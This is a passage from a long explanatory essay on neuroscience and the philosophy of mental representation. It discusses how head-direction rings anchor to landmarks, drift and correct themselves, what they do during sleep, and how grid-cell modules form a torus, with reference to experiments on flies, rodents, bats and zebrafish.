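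The standard experiment in rodents is to rotate a landmark and see whether the cells' preferred directions rotate with it. *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites work from the 1990s by Taube, Knierim and others showing that when a visual cue moves around a rat, the preferred directions of all its head-direction cells rotate together. If a white card moves from the north wall to the east wall and fully controls the preferred directions, a cell that preferred north now prefers east. The ring is unchanged, but a has increased by 90°.

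Landmarks therefore seem to affect the offset more than the ring itself. Experiments in which Grieves and colleagues rotated rats support this, because visual cues made the cells' preferred directions much more stable during rotation but made their tuning only slightly sharper. Bassett and colleagues concluded that senses other than vision can also anchor the ring, after finding more stable head-direction cells in rat pups in a 20-centimetre box than in a 62-centimetre one, even before the pups' eyes had opened.

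Street (2019), in *Cortical contributions to landmark integration in the rodent head direction system*, surrounded rats with a panorama that shaded gradually from black to grey and back. Head-direction cells could use it, but less reliably than landmarks with edges. Damage to the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays visual signals to the cortex, weakened cue cards' control over the cells, and more extensive damage weakened it further.

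A cue's history also affects how strongly it controls head-direction cells. According to the review *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, James Knierim and colleagues found that the stability of the cells' firing depends on how stable the animal perceives the landmarks to be. In their 1995 experiment, they disoriented half of their rats before every training session, so the cue card had no consistent relation to those rats' internal sense of direction. The card later controlled the head-direction cells of these rats much more weakly than those of the other rats.

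Nearby objects and walls may also have little influence when the wider surroundings provide a steadier reference. *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers over head direction* tested rats in a four-compartment maze. If head-direction cells had aligned with each compartment's walls, their preferred directions would have shifted by 60° between neighbouring compartments, but the study found no strong evidence of shifts that large. *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion* reports that the cells kept their preferred directions when researchers placed a rat's home cage in the arena, and when they rotated the cage and moved it to the edge.

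### How a fly learns its offset

Skaggs and colleagues suggested in their 1994 model that the brain learns the link between landmarks and ring positions. In the fly, this learning probably happens where visual cells called ring neurons, or R neurons, inhibit the compass neurons. Each ring neuron responds to objects in one part of the visual field, but its axon reaches compass neurons all around the ellipsoid body, so the anatomy allows any visual position to be paired with any ring position.

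Fisher and colleagues recorded 73 compass neurons while flashing a bright bar at random positions around the fly. The bar inhibited almost every neuron at some positions but not others. Within a fly, neighbouring neurons responded to neighbouring bar positions. Across flies, however, a neuron's place in the ring did not predict which positions inhibited it, so the mapping from the visual world to the ring differs between individuals.

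Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, modelled how such a mapping could arise. In a simplified form, their learning rule is

Δwⱼₖ = η cⱼ (m − vₖ)

Here wⱼₖ is the strength with which visual neuron k inhibits compass neuron j, and Δwⱼₖ is its change. The activities of the compass neuron and the visual neuron are cⱼ and vₖ, both between 0 and 1. η sets the speed of learning, and m is a number between 0 and 1. The inhibition weakens when both neurons are fully active, strengthens when only the compass neuron is active, and stays the same when the compass neuron is silent.

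Suppose a fly first sees the sun straight ahead while its bump is at position 3. The visual neuron for "straight ahead" comes to inhibit position 3 less, while the silent visual neurons come to inhibit it more. The fly then turns right by 45°, and the turning signals move the bump to position 4. The sun is now 45° to the fly's left, so the visual neuron for "45° left" comes to inhibit position 4 less. After a full turn, each visual neuron has one position that it inhibits least. The next time the sun appears straight ahead, position 3 receives the least inhibition, and competition within the ring brings the bump there. If the bump had started at position 6, the same process would have produced an equally consistent mapping, shifted by three positions.

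Kim and colleagues tested this by imposing an offset. They used a laser to create a bump at a chosen place in the ring and showed the fly a scene at a chosen angle to it. They then moved the bump through eight positions, moving the scene with it to keep the angle constant. After five minutes, they switched off the laser and let the fly control the scene again. The bump kept the new offset. The procedure did not have this effect in darkness or in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

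They also imposed a mirror-image mapping by training the fly with the bump and scene moving in the wrong relation. Afterwards, the scene drove the bump backwards round the ring. The plasticity can therefore produce any of the sixteen mappings in the small example, but the turning signals oppose eight of them, because they push the bump one way while vision pushes it the other. In the model, the turning signals eventually corrected the inversion. The trials with real flies were probably too short to show whether the same happens in them. A rotated mapping creates no such conflict, and in the model it became stronger with use.

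The fly does not need to learn every pairing separately. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with the bump restricted to part of the ring, and the new offset afterwards held around the whole ring in 6 of 10 flies trained on half of it and 7 of 20 trained on only 60°. This is probably because the turning signals move the bump from the trained part into the untrained part without changing the offset, so the visual connections there can learn it too. The relation between neighbouring ring states thus affects the processing, as Shea's criterion requires, because it lets a few pairings determine the rest.

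Fisher and colleagues changed the mapping without moving the bump artificially. Flies walked in a virtual world with one bright bar, then for 20 minutes with two identical bars on opposite sides, then with one again. With two bars, the view repeated every half turn, and the offset switched back and forth between two values about 180° apart. During a full turn, the bump often crossed one half of the ring twice and skipped the other half. In about half of the experiments, the offset kept switching or settled at a new value after the second bar disappeared.

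Separate recordings from single neurons agree with the learning rule. Training with two bars changed the visual inputs to some compass neurons that had responded strongly to heading during the training. Neurons that had barely responded to heading, perhaps because the bump had skipped them, kept almost the same inputs, as expected if inputs don't change when cⱼ is close to zero.

Larval zebrafish, vertebrates with very small brains, seem to use a similar method. In *Plastic landmark anchoring in zebrafish compass neurons*, Tanaka and Portugues showed the fish a virtual scene with a sun and dark bars. The ring followed the scene better than chance in 15 of 25 fish, with an offset that varied from fish to fish. When a second sun appeared opposite the first, the offset became unstable, and it remained less stable after the second sun had gone. The correlations among the cells persisted while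 the second sun was present, so the ring kept its structure even though its offset from the scene was unstable.

### Weeks, and an island

Learned offsets can last for weeks. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* describes a 2026 study led by Adrien Peyrache, in which mice explored a circular enclosure five days a week for four weeks. Their head-direction cells kept the same preferred directions throughout. Mice that then spent up to six weeks exploring other places showed some drift when they returned, but the original alignment was still recognisable. A single visit to a new environment established a new alignment that was still in place four weeks later. Mice that visited four environments once a week showed more drift, but pairs of cells kept the same angle between their preferred directions in every experiment.

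The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved in the mouse study, told The Transmitter that its low drift may be partly due to the method, which left out cells that stopped responding from one day to the next. Smaller samples have also shown low drift. *Nucleus reuniens of the thalamus contains head direction cells* followed 22 cells in rats for at least two days, three of them for two weeks or more, and found no change in their preferred directions.

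These enclosures are small enough for an animal to see most of the landmarks at once. For *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025) took six wild-caught fruit bats to an uninhabited island off East Africa, about 350 by 250 metres. Each bat carried a device that recorded its neural activity and GPS position as it flew at night. Cliffs, boulders and tents always hid much of the island, so the visible landmarks changed from place to place.

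Of 406 neurons, 97 were head-direction cells, and their preferred directions were similar across the island. The western and southern shores run at about 90° to each other, so if the cells had aligned with the nearest shore, their preferred directions would have differed by about 90° between the two. The median difference was less than 30°. The cells also kept their preferred directions when bats flew over parts of the island they had never visited.

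The bats' cells don't seem to rely on the moon, which would be an unreliable landmark because it moves. Palgi and colleagues recorded 20 cells both with the moon visible and with it below the horizon or behind clouds, and found no systematic change. The earth's magnetic field can't explain why the cells' preferred directions were stable outdoors either, because they rotated between the open air and a flight tent on the same island, where the field was the same. The preferred directions also took several nights to settle. On the first two nights, some shifted a lot within ten minutes, one by 123°, but on later nights they hardly moved. Palgi and colleagues think that the bats learned the arrangement of many landmarks and combined them into one sense of direction.

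The study provides limited evidence about single cells. The researchers moved the electrodes every day to find new neurons, so they could not follow the same cell from night to night. They also used flight direction instead of head direction, because they could measure it more precisely and the two were closely correlated.

### Which kind of direction

A ring whose offset depends on landmarks could have at least three kinds of content. A state might stand for the head's bearing relative to a particular landmark, such as "the card is 30° to my left". It might stand for a direction in a frame that the brain sets up for each environment, with its own equivalent of north. Or perhaps only the movement from one state to another has content, namely that the head has turned by a certain angle.

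A claim about content doesn't directly predict what neurons will do, since a representation can be wrong. But if the ring is usually accurate, the three proposals lead to different expectations:

| Event | Bearing relative to a landmark | Direction in a local frame | Change of direction only | What researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal passes a landmark without turning | State changes | State stays | State stays | It stayed in rats and bats |
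| The only landmark jumps | State changes | State changes if the landmark anchors the frame | State stays | It usually changed in flies |
| One object among many moves | State changes if this is the landmark | State stays | State stays | It stayed in rats when the home cage moved |
| The animal returns weeks later | The old offset returns | The old offset returns | Any offset will do | It returned in mice, with some drift |

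The evidence from rats and bats favours a local frame. Taube's team found no sign that preferred directions converge on the cue card, and Palgi and colleagues found no such pattern round any single landmark on the island. Knierim's experiment also counts against the idea that a state stands for the bearing of a single landmark. If a state meant "the card is 30° to my left", it would be accurate wherever the card was, so the card's unreliability as a guide to direction would be no reason to disregard the card. Unreliability matters if the card is evidence for something else, such as which way the rat faces in its surroundings.

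The fly is harder to classify because, in most of these experiments, the virtual landmark behaves as if infinitely far away. Its bearing changes only when the fly turns, so the first two proposals give the same answer in every case. Kim and colleagues suspect that the fly's ring does not correct for movement past nearby objects, which would make it a local compass at best. In their simulations, however, learning was too slow to tie the ring to nearby objects and tied it to distant ones instead. Fisher and colleagues add that the ring neurons they studied respond best to isolated objects such as the sun, whose bearing does not change when the fly moves without turning.

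A mouse's ring can take up the same offset after four weeks. The idea that the ring represents only changes of direction does not explain this, although it fits the fact that the angles between cells stay constant from one environment to the next. The content also cannot be just the physical rotation of the head. In *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*, mice with their heads held still moved a floating chamber around themselves, and cells in a part of the cortex connected with the head-direction system followed the mouse's orientation relative to the chamber.

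Landmarks don't fully determine which direction a ring state stands for. If an experimenter rotates the card by 90° while a rat is out of the room, and the ring state shifts to match, the ring is accurate relative to the card but 90° off relative to the building. Which frame matters depends on what the rat is trying to do. A rat that uses the ring to find food will go the right way if the food moved with the card, but the wrong way if the food stayed near the door.

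### Whether an arbitrary offset is a defect

The ring's offset differs from fly to fly, but the fly's steering circuit can tolerate this offset as long as the heading and the goal share it. Similarly, a hiker can walk a straight course with a compass whose dial has slipped by 40°, as long as the dial doesn't slip again between choosing the course and following it.

Flies manage well with arbitrary angles. The lecture *How Do Flies Navigate* describes 2019 experiments by Green, Vijayan and colleagues in which flies walked for minutes at a steady angle to a bright bar, and the angle varied from fly to fly. When the researchers blocked the output of the compass neurons, the flies no longer held a stable course. The behaviour requires a consistent ring, but no particular position on it has to stand for north.

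In this respect a ring state resembles a conventional mark, such as the letter N for north on a map. Another letter would have worked as well if everyone used it. In the fly, the convention has to be shared only by populations of neurons within one brain. Different flies can have different offsets, so a researcher who wants to decode several flies must calibrate the ring separately for each. The sign of the mapping is less conventional than the offset, because the turning signals determine it.

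Changing an arbitrary offset causes a problem if something else still depends on the old one. Suppose a fly has stored a goal and retraining then shifts its offset by 90°. When the training begins, the bump is 90° off according to the mapping the fly has already learned. Five minutes later, the scene itself puts the bump in the new position, so the states seem to have acquired new contents and become accurate again. But if the stored goal has not shifted with them, the fly will walk 90° off course, as if the steering circuit were still using the old contents. On Shea's theory, the states would probably not acquire new contents until some feedback, such as learning from failed journeys, had stabilised a new use of the ring. Neither Fisher's team nor Kim's tested whether a retrained fly misses a goal that it stored before the training.

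## Drift in darkness and activity during sleep

When a rat walks around in the dark, its ring's offset gradually changes without any retraining. This change is called drift. Researchers have tested whether rats miss a goal when their ring has drifted. If a rat's path is off by the same angle as its ring, that is evidence that the ring misrepresents something.

A ring is wrong about the head's direction only if it still works as a direction signal but gives the wrong direction. Activity unrelated to the head's direction is not an error in this sense. Grieves and colleagues saw both conditions in the same cells. Rotating rats in the dark abolished the cells' direction tuning. Soon after the rotation stopped, the cells were sharply tuned again, even without visual cues, but their preferred directions were off by a random angle.

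The ring usually stays intact when the bump drifts away from the head's true direction. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, a study of sighted and blind mice, found both the drift and the intact ring when the mice could use neither sight nor smell. In rat pups, Bassett and colleagues found that the decoded direction moved just as smoothly when it was drifting as when it was stable.

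### How small errors add up

Suppose a rat in the dark keeps turning its head 60° to the left and then 60° back to the right. The table shows how far the direction encoded by the ring is from the head's true direction for each of three small errors in the network.

| Mistake | After 2 turns | After 20 turns | After 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers 5% too little of every turn | 0° | 0° | 0° |
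| Registers 5% too little of left turns only | 3° | 30° | 150° |
| Makes a random error of about 3° on each turn | 4° | 13° | 30° |

A shortfall that is the same on both sides cancels out here, but it would add 18° of error for each full circle if the rat kept circling the same way. A shortfall on only one side produces an error that grows in proportion to the number of turns. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of that number. In every case, the bump looks the same after 100 turns as it did at the start, so one can't tell from the ring alone how far off it is.

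*A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction* put a simulated ring on a robot that turned on the spot without using landmarks. Its error was about 5° over the first revolution but reached 94.5° after three minutes. Mice show the same trend in their behaviour. In *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*, mice searched for an object in the dark and then returned to their home base. Their homing errors increased with both the distance and the duration of the search. In the light, homing error was not significantly related to either.

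### When the animal goes wrong with its ring

In the doctoral thesis *Neural compass or epiphenomenon?*, van der Meer (2007) asks whether the head-direction system is a compass or a by-product, and points out that the brain need not use everything that an experimenter can decode from it. In one task, rats had to return to a starting place that changed on every trial, so only their internal sense of direction could guide them. Damage to the lateral mammillary nuclei, which abolishes direction tuning further along the pathway, made rats worse at this. In intact rats, the head-direction signal correlated with the return path they chose.

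In 2012 Stephane Valerio and Jeffrey Taube reported a closer match. They recorded head-direction cells while rats found their way back to a home base. In The Dartmouth's *Study analyzes brains navigation capabilities* (2012), Taube explains that as soon as a rat took its first step, the cells' firing showed whether the rat would go wrong and by how much. This timing excludes the possibility that the rat strayed first and its ring shifted as a result.

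To see what a match in size implies, suppose home is 2 metres to the north and the ring is 20° clockwise of the head. The rat turns until its ring is in the state for north. Its head then points 20° west of north, and after walking 2 metres the rat is about 0.7 metres from home. If the ring were 20° counterclockwise of the head instead, the rat would miss to the east. If the ring were merely broken, there would be no reason to expect errors of a particular size and direction.

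This is the best behavioural argument that the ring represents the direction of the head in the surroundings. If the ring represents only the running total of turning signals, we have to explain the miss by adding that the rest of the brain treats this total as the direction of the head. But then the rest of the brain is using the ring as a heading signal, which largely settles what the ring represents on theories that tie content to use.

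The recordings show only a correlation. Poor signals from the inner ear could cause errors in both the ring and some other system that actually steers the rat. In 2017 a team led by William Butler and Jeffrey Taube therefore interfered with the head-direction signal, using light to inhibit the nucleus prepositus, a brainstem area that helps supply the head-direction system with information about movement. In darkness, the head-direction cells became unstable, although the rats moved about normally. The same inhibition made rats set off in wrong directions on their way home, and the size and direction of these errors fell within a range that corresponded to the cells' instability.

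The experiment shows that disturbing this pathway disrupts homing by about the expected amount. It is less direct than the laser experiments in flies, because the team disturbed an input to the ring instead of placing the bump at a chosen angle. Other systems downstream of the same input, such as grid cells, could have contributed to the errors. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that on dark trials, the drift in the orientation of a mouse's grid pattern predicted the direction in which the mouse ran home. That might be because the grid cells inherit their error from the head-direction cells, but the correlation alone cannot establish this.

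A philosopher could also accept all the evidence and reject the conclusion. Neander holds that a state's content depends on what the mechanism producing it was selected to respond to. On that view, one could say that the ring registers its inputs correctly and the inputs are wrong. Egan could say that "heading" is the natural gloss for anyone who wants to explain homing. But the matching errors do rule out the view that the choice of content makes no difference to explanation. To predict where the rat ends up, we need the angle between the ring and the surroundings, and we can get that angle from the running total only if we also know which way the rat is really facing.

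### Correcting the ring

Valerio and Taube also found that after small errors the cells returned to their original preferred directions, which the researchers call resetting. After large errors the cells adopted new preferred directions and kept them, which is remapping. In Blumberg's *Researchers explore how the brain perceives direction and location*, Taube calls these two qualitatively different responses and says that anyone who studies how animals correct errors has to tell them apart.

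Resetting and remapping also differ in what they imply about content. Resetting restores the old relation between ring states and directions, as if the drifted ring had been wrong, while remapping replaces that relation, so the states may come to stand for different directions and be accurate again. Van der Meer draws a similar distinction between drift and a change of reference direction. An experimenter who sees only that a cell's preferred direction has moved by 60° cannot tell whether the ring has drifted or the reference direction has changed. The rat's behaviour can help, because if the rat now misses home by 60°, the ring has drifted.

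In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) observed the correction as it happened by imaging up to 255 thalamic cells at once in mice. The mice were on a small platform surrounded by a circular screen that showed a white stripe as a landmark. The researchers switched the stripe off for two minutes, and the bump drifted. When they switched the stripe on again 90° from its old position, the bump rotated to match, passing through all the angles in between. Some of these corrections took more than 30 seconds.

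The cells' total activity varied as well as the angle they represented. This total, which Ajabi and colleagues call network gain, fell when the stripe reappeared, and fell more in fast corrections than in slow ones. It was also lower when the bump had to move further, which suggests to them that gain depends on an estimate of the error between the ring and the landmark. In darkness, gain stayed fairly high while the bump was at the position for the missing stripe and dropped when the bump pointed away from it. The size of the bump therefore contains a trace of the landmark and perhaps a measure of certainty. Ajabi and colleagues leave open whether this trace helps to guide the mouse.

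A signal that falls further as the discrepancy between ring and landmark grows comes close to meeting Gładziejewski's condition of error detection. But the brain is comparing two sources of information, and either may be wrong. In this experiment the landmark was wrong because it had been moved, so "correcting" a ring that was accurate about the room would have made it inaccurate. Smells, self-motion and other cues still supported the original alignment. When the mice saw the moved stripe for only 20 seconds, the ring tended to rotate back in the dark period that followed. It did so much less after they had seen the stripe for two minutes.

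Perhaps no navigator can detect errors any better than this. A ship's officer who checks a position worked out from speed and course against a bearing on a lighthouse also has no infallible third source. But the officer has a reason to trust the lighthouse more, and a mouse's experience of stable landmarks could give it a similar reason to trust them.

Another of Ajabi's experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that the ring represents only a running total of turning signals. The stripe circled the mouse for seven minutes at 1.5° or 3° per second, and the ring followed it. When the stripe disappeared, the ring kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed. Ajabi and colleagues reproduced this in a model in which vision recalibrates the effect of turning signals on the bump. If the ring only had to add up those signals, a mismatch with the view would be no reason to recalibrate.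 Recalibration makes sense if the total is supposed to match the head's direction in the surroundings, although the misleading stripe made the match worse in this experiment.

### The ring while the head is still

During sleep, the activity of head-direction cells no longer tracks the direction of the head. Adrien Peyrache and colleagues reported in 2015 that pairs of these cells nevertheless keep their correlations. Cells that fire together in a waking mouse also fire together when it sleeps, while cells with opposite preferred directions do not. In 2019, the team led by Chaudhuri and Fiete found that the activity of the whole population stays on the same ring in REM sleep as in waking. In non-REM sleep, a single angle could not fully describe the activity, which varied in further dimensions. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also found a ring in both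 waking and REM sleep. The two analyses used different methods but drew on recordings from Peyrache's earlier work, so they are not fully independent.

These results show that the ring's shape does not come from the directions in which the head points, but they leave open whether the moving bump means anything to a sleeping mouse. Senzai and Scanziani (2022), in *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements*, looked for a sign of this in the eyes, because an awake mouse moves its eyes quickly in the direction it turns its head. They recorded 30 to 72 head-direction cells in each of six mice and used small head-mounted cameras to film the eyes, which mice do not always close in sleep. They trained a decoder on waking activity and applied it to REM sleep to obtain a "virtual heading".

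The bump moved during REM sleep at speeds similar to those of real turns. When the eyes jumped after at least 400 milliseconds of rest, they jumped in the direction the virtual heading was turning, and larger jumps went with larger turns. Senzai and Scanziani conclude that the mouse's brain is doing something like virtual navigation, and that the bump is not just moving at random.

The analysis of these "leading" jumps covers only 330 of the 6,689 rapid eye movements in the recordings. Most of the movements that closely followed another went the opposite way, bringing the eye back towards the centre. In an awake mouse, reflexes that respond to head motion do this, but a sleeping mouse's head is not moving. Senzai and Scanziani suggest that activity in the brainstem's vestibular nuclei might still trigger the movements. Such activity could also drive both the eyes and the ring, in which case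 their agreement would show that they share an input.

### What a sleeping ring could represent

If the ring states mean the same in sleep as in waking, a mouse misrepresents its heading when it lies with its head to the north and its bump passes through the position for east. It would then be misrepresenting its heading for much of REM sleep. Teleological theories can allow this, since a part can have a function that it is not performing. But the argument from homing errors does not support this reading, because the sleeping mouse does nothing that is off by 90°. The main reason to call the state false is that we have assumed it keeps its waking content during sleep.

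A simulation would have a remembered or imagined turn as its target, so it would not be false merely because the real head is still. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences hints at this when it describes the ring in sleep "as if dreaming of past head-direction trajectories". *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* also describes the system in REM sleep as representing a drifting, internally generated virtual direction. If this is right, the sleeping ring meets the condition of decouplability, which the waking ring has trouble meeting. The eye movements fit this reading well, but they don't establish what would make a simulated turn accurate, because Senzai and Scanziani compared the virtual turns with the eyes and not with any particular turn the mouse had made or was going to make.

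The activity could also serve no purpose, since random disturbances are enough to move the bump in a ring attractor. Coordination with the eyes does not exclude this, because a randomly drifting bump could still drive eye movements. Even a resemblance to the previous day's activity would not be decisive. *Integration of sleep homeostasis and navigation in Drosophila* describes a computer model of the fly's ring linked to the regulation of sleep. During sleep, the model's bump moves by itself and revisits the positions it occupied while the model was awake, even though nothing in the model is rehearsing a journey.

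On Shea's approach, whether activity during sleep represents anything depends on what uses it. If REM activity helped a mouse remember routes because its virtual turns matched the turns on those routes, the states could represent those turns. If nothing used the match, the same states would have content only when the mouse was awake. Similarly, a student who repeats "turn left" in a language class is not giving anyone a wrong direction, even though a navigator uses the same words to give directions.

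The recordings count against a false heading signal more than against the other possibilities, because a coordinated system that runs through turns while the body lies still does not look like a faulty compass. They cannot yet distinguish simulation from idling. That would take an experiment like the one on homing. Researchers would shift or disrupt the virtual turns during REM sleep and test whether the animal later makes corresponding errors on a route.

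### A direction signal that alternates in waking rats

The doubt about current heading also applies when animals are awake. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) describe recording hundreds of cells at a time in 16 rats, in and around the region that contains grid cells. Activity there rises and falls with the theta rhythm, in cycles of about an eighth of a second. The direction decoded from each cycle pointed alternately about 20° to the left and right of the rat's head direction. In the three rats with the most recorded cells, the angle was closer to 28°. The position decoded from grid cells swept about 20 centimetres outwards from the rat in each cycle, alternating sides in step with the decoded direction.

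If this signal represents the current direction of the head, it is wrong by 20° several times a second. Rats with a drifted ring walk home at the wrong angle, but these rats did not zigzag, and the alternation was strongest when they ran fast and straight. It also did not follow side-to-side movements of the head. Without a matching error in behaviour, we have little reason to call the alternation an error.

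The signal does predict the direction of the sweep in the grid cells. The two directions differed by only about 4° on average, and the timing of spikes suggests how the signal could control the sweep. Direction cells seem to excite cells tuned to both grid position and direction, which in turn excite grid cells whose firing fields lie a little further along in that direction. For the grid cells, the signal works less as a report of which way the animal is facing than as an instruction about where to sample. Vollan and colleagues also simulated an agent that always sampled the direction least covered by its recent sweeps, and it settled into the same left–right pattern.

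The sweeps also pointed off the sides of a raised track, towards places that the rats had never visited and could not reach, which counts against reading them as deliberation about where to go next. They continued in darkness and in REM sleep. In REM sleep the direction and position signals stayed aligned, which agrees with Senzai and Scanziani's view that the sleeping brain is coordinated across systems. But a pattern that runs the same way whether or not there is anything to explore could equally be a built-in rhythm, so the sweeps support the idling reading about as much as the simulation reading.

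An ordinary tuning curve, averaged over a whole session, would have hidden all this because deviations to the left and right cancel, making the cells look like broadly tuned head-direction cells. Van der Meer warned in 2007 that curves built from 8 to 16 minutes of recording might conceal faster changes. The usual interpretation still fits some head-direction cells, because Vollan and colleagues found a smaller group, without the theta rhythm, that kept following the tracked direction of the head.

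Even cells that follow the head may not represent exactly where it points now. Head-direction cells in the thalamus tend to fire slightly ahead of the head's movement, which could mean that they represent where the head will point a moment later. Van der Meer proposes a more modest explanation, that the lead arises from how the network processes head movements and varies with how quickly those movements change. This model accounted for up to 80% of the variation in the lead, none of which earlier models had explained. If this model is correct, a cell can fire early without representing the head's future direction.

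## Grid cells and the torus

The head-direction ring has the same shape as the set of directions an animal can face. The joint activity of grid cells forms a torus, but the floor a rat walks on is not shaped like one, because a rat that keeps walking straight ahead never returns to where it started. Each state of the torus must therefore correspond to many places.

### Hexagonal firing fields and modules

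Grid cells lie in and around the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the input to the hippocampus. Neuroscientists in Norway described the cells' firing pattern in 2005. As a rat wanders around a box, each grid cell fires in patches, called firing fields, at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. Each field has six nearest neighbours, so the pattern is hexagonal. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) note in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* that the cell fires in a field whichever route the rat took to reach it.

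Nearby grid cells often share the same spacing and orientation and differ only in where their fields fall. A group of such cells is called a grid module. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats and found that spacing changes across the entorhinal cortex in steps rather than smoothly. In one rat the spacings clustered around 39, 48, 65 and 98 centimetres, and across rats each module's spacing was on average 1.42 times that of the next smaller module. They found at most four or five modules in any rat, and estimate that the whole region has fewer than ten. Modules overlap in the tissue, and cells with neighbouring fields need not be neighbours in the brain, so the torus, like the rodent's head-direction ring, is not visible in the anatomy.

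### Why one module forms a torus

Modellers often treat a grid cell's firing pattern as the sum of three plane waves, as *Hexagons all the way down* does. Imagine three sets of parallel ripples crossing the floor at 60° to one another. The cell fires most where three crests meet. One way to write its rate is

f = b + A [cos(α − a) + cos(β − c) + cos((β − α) − (c − a))]

Here α and β are the phases of the first two waves at the rat's position, or how far each wave is through its cycle. The third phase is always the difference between the other two. The cell's angles a and c determine where its fields fall, b is its average rate, and A is the height of each wave.

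If the rat walks one grid spacing along one axis of the lattice, α goes through a full 360° and β does not change. Because all the cells in the module have the same spacing and orientation, they all return to their starting firing rates. A walk of one spacing along a second axis does the same with β. A rhombus with sides one spacing long therefore contains every combination of α and β once, and these combinations repeat in the same arrangement across the rest of the floor.

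*Locations in the Neocortex* describes a module's activity as a bump that moves across such a rhombus as the animal walks. When the bump leaves through one edge, it re-enters through the opposite one, so opposite edges are the same line. Gluing one pair of opposite edges together makes a tube, and gluing the ends of the tube makes a torus. The activity forms a torus only if the module has enough cells, because with only a few, different places inside one rhombus can also produce the same rates.

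This derivation does not assume any connections between cells. Any collection of cells with these firing fields would produce a torus, just as eight separate wires from a compass would produce a ring. Finding a torus while a rat explores an open box therefore adds little to what the single-cell maps already show. Testing for a torus is more informative when those maps are distorted, or when the rat is asleep and there is no map.

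### What one module leaves open, and what several can settle

A state of one module is compatible with many positions, separated by whole numbers of grid spacings along the grid's axes. In a box 1.5 metres square, with a spacing of 50 centimetres, there are about ten such positions. In terms of Shea's definition of structural correspondence, no function can assign each state to one position, but a function could assign each state to a set of positions or to a position within the repeating tile.

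A module's recent history contains more information than its present state. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (2025) treats the plane as tiled by parallelograms, each of which maps onto the torus. Someone who follows the activity continuously can count the edges it crosses to recover the rat's path, but they still need to know which tile the rat started in.

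Several modules with different spacings can narrow down an animal's position at a single moment. Suppose a rat lives on a line with positions numbered 0 to 59 and has three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps. Each module registers only the remainder after dividing the position by its period. At position 47, the remainders are 2, 3 and 2.

| Modules used | Remainders | Positions that fit |
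|---|---|---|
| Period 3 | 2 | 20 positions: 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 59 |
| Periods 3 and 4 | 2, 3 | 11, 23, 35, 47, 59 |
| Periods 3, 4 and 5 | 2, 3, 2 | 47 |

If no two periods share a common factor, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that each combination of remainders occurs exactly once before the pattern repeats, here after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps. The three modules need only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 states between them to distinguish these 60 positions.

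The code also suits path integration. If the rat moves 6 steps forward to position 53, each module adds 6 and drops any whole periods, which gives 2, 1 and 3, the remainders of 53. Fiete and colleagues point out that no module needs to pass anything to another, whereas decimal addition requires carrying digits.

However, a small error in one module can cause a large error in the combined position. If the module with period 5 slips by one step at position 47, the remainders become 2, 3 and 3, which belong to position 23. A consumer that used only this module would be off by one step, but one that combined all three would be off by 24. How badly the activity misrepresents the rat's position, if it does, therefore depends on what reads it. Fiete and colleagues see an advantage in these large jumps. A rat that never leaves positions 40 to 59 can't be at 23, so its brain could in principle detect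 the error.

Real spacings are not whole numbers, and noisy neurons do not give exact remainders. With periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres, the exact phases repeat only after more than 23 metres. But after just 108 centimetres the remainders are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 centimetres, which a decoder with a precision of 1 centimetre could not distinguish from the starting point. Adding modules compensates for this imprecision. Fiete and colleagues calculated that twelve modules, each read to within a fifth of its spacing, could distinguish positions over about 2 kilometres in each direction. Stensola's estimate now suggests that twelve is too many, and because the range grows exponentially with the number of modules, having even a few fewer would greatly reduce it.

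*A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) proposes instead that the modules work from coarse to fine. The widest grid gives a rough position and each narrower one refines it, so the range is only as long as the largest spacing. The theory minimises the number of neurons needed for a given precision, and for realistic neurons it predicts a ratio between successive spacings of 1.4 to 1.7. The measured ratio, 1.42, is just within those limits. The two theories differ on which distant places a given pattern of activity can tell apart, and the firing fields alone do not show which theory is right.

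Experimenters find that having several modules helps them decode position. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* used recordings from three rats but decoded positions in only two, because the third rat's cells all came from one module.

### How persistent homology finds a torus

A torus in a space with a hundred or more dimensions cannot be seen directly, and methods that squash it into three dimensions for a picture can distort it. Persistent homology looks for its holes instead:

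1. Put a ball of radius zero around every data point.
2. Make all the balls grow at the same rate, and treat balls that overlap as one connected object.
3. Record the radius at which each feature of this object appears and the radius at which it vanishes. The features are separate pieces, loops, and voids (enclosed hollows like the inside of a football).
4. Draw each feature as a bar from the first radius to the second. The whole set of bars is a barcode.
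5. Compare the long bars with those of known shapes.

If we record the eight neurons with cosine tuning at eight directions 45° apart, their rates give eight points on a circle with a radius of 20 spikes per second, and neighbouring points are 15.3 apart. Balls growing around these points touch their neighbours at a radius of about 7.7, joining the eight pieces into a single loop. At a radius of 20 the balls meet in the middle and the loop vanishes. Noise also creates loops when a few points happen to surround a gap, but most of these fill in soon after they appear.

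| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One loop of the torus runs around the tube, and the other runs around the central hole. The void is the hollow inside the tube.

### The torus in running and sleeping rats

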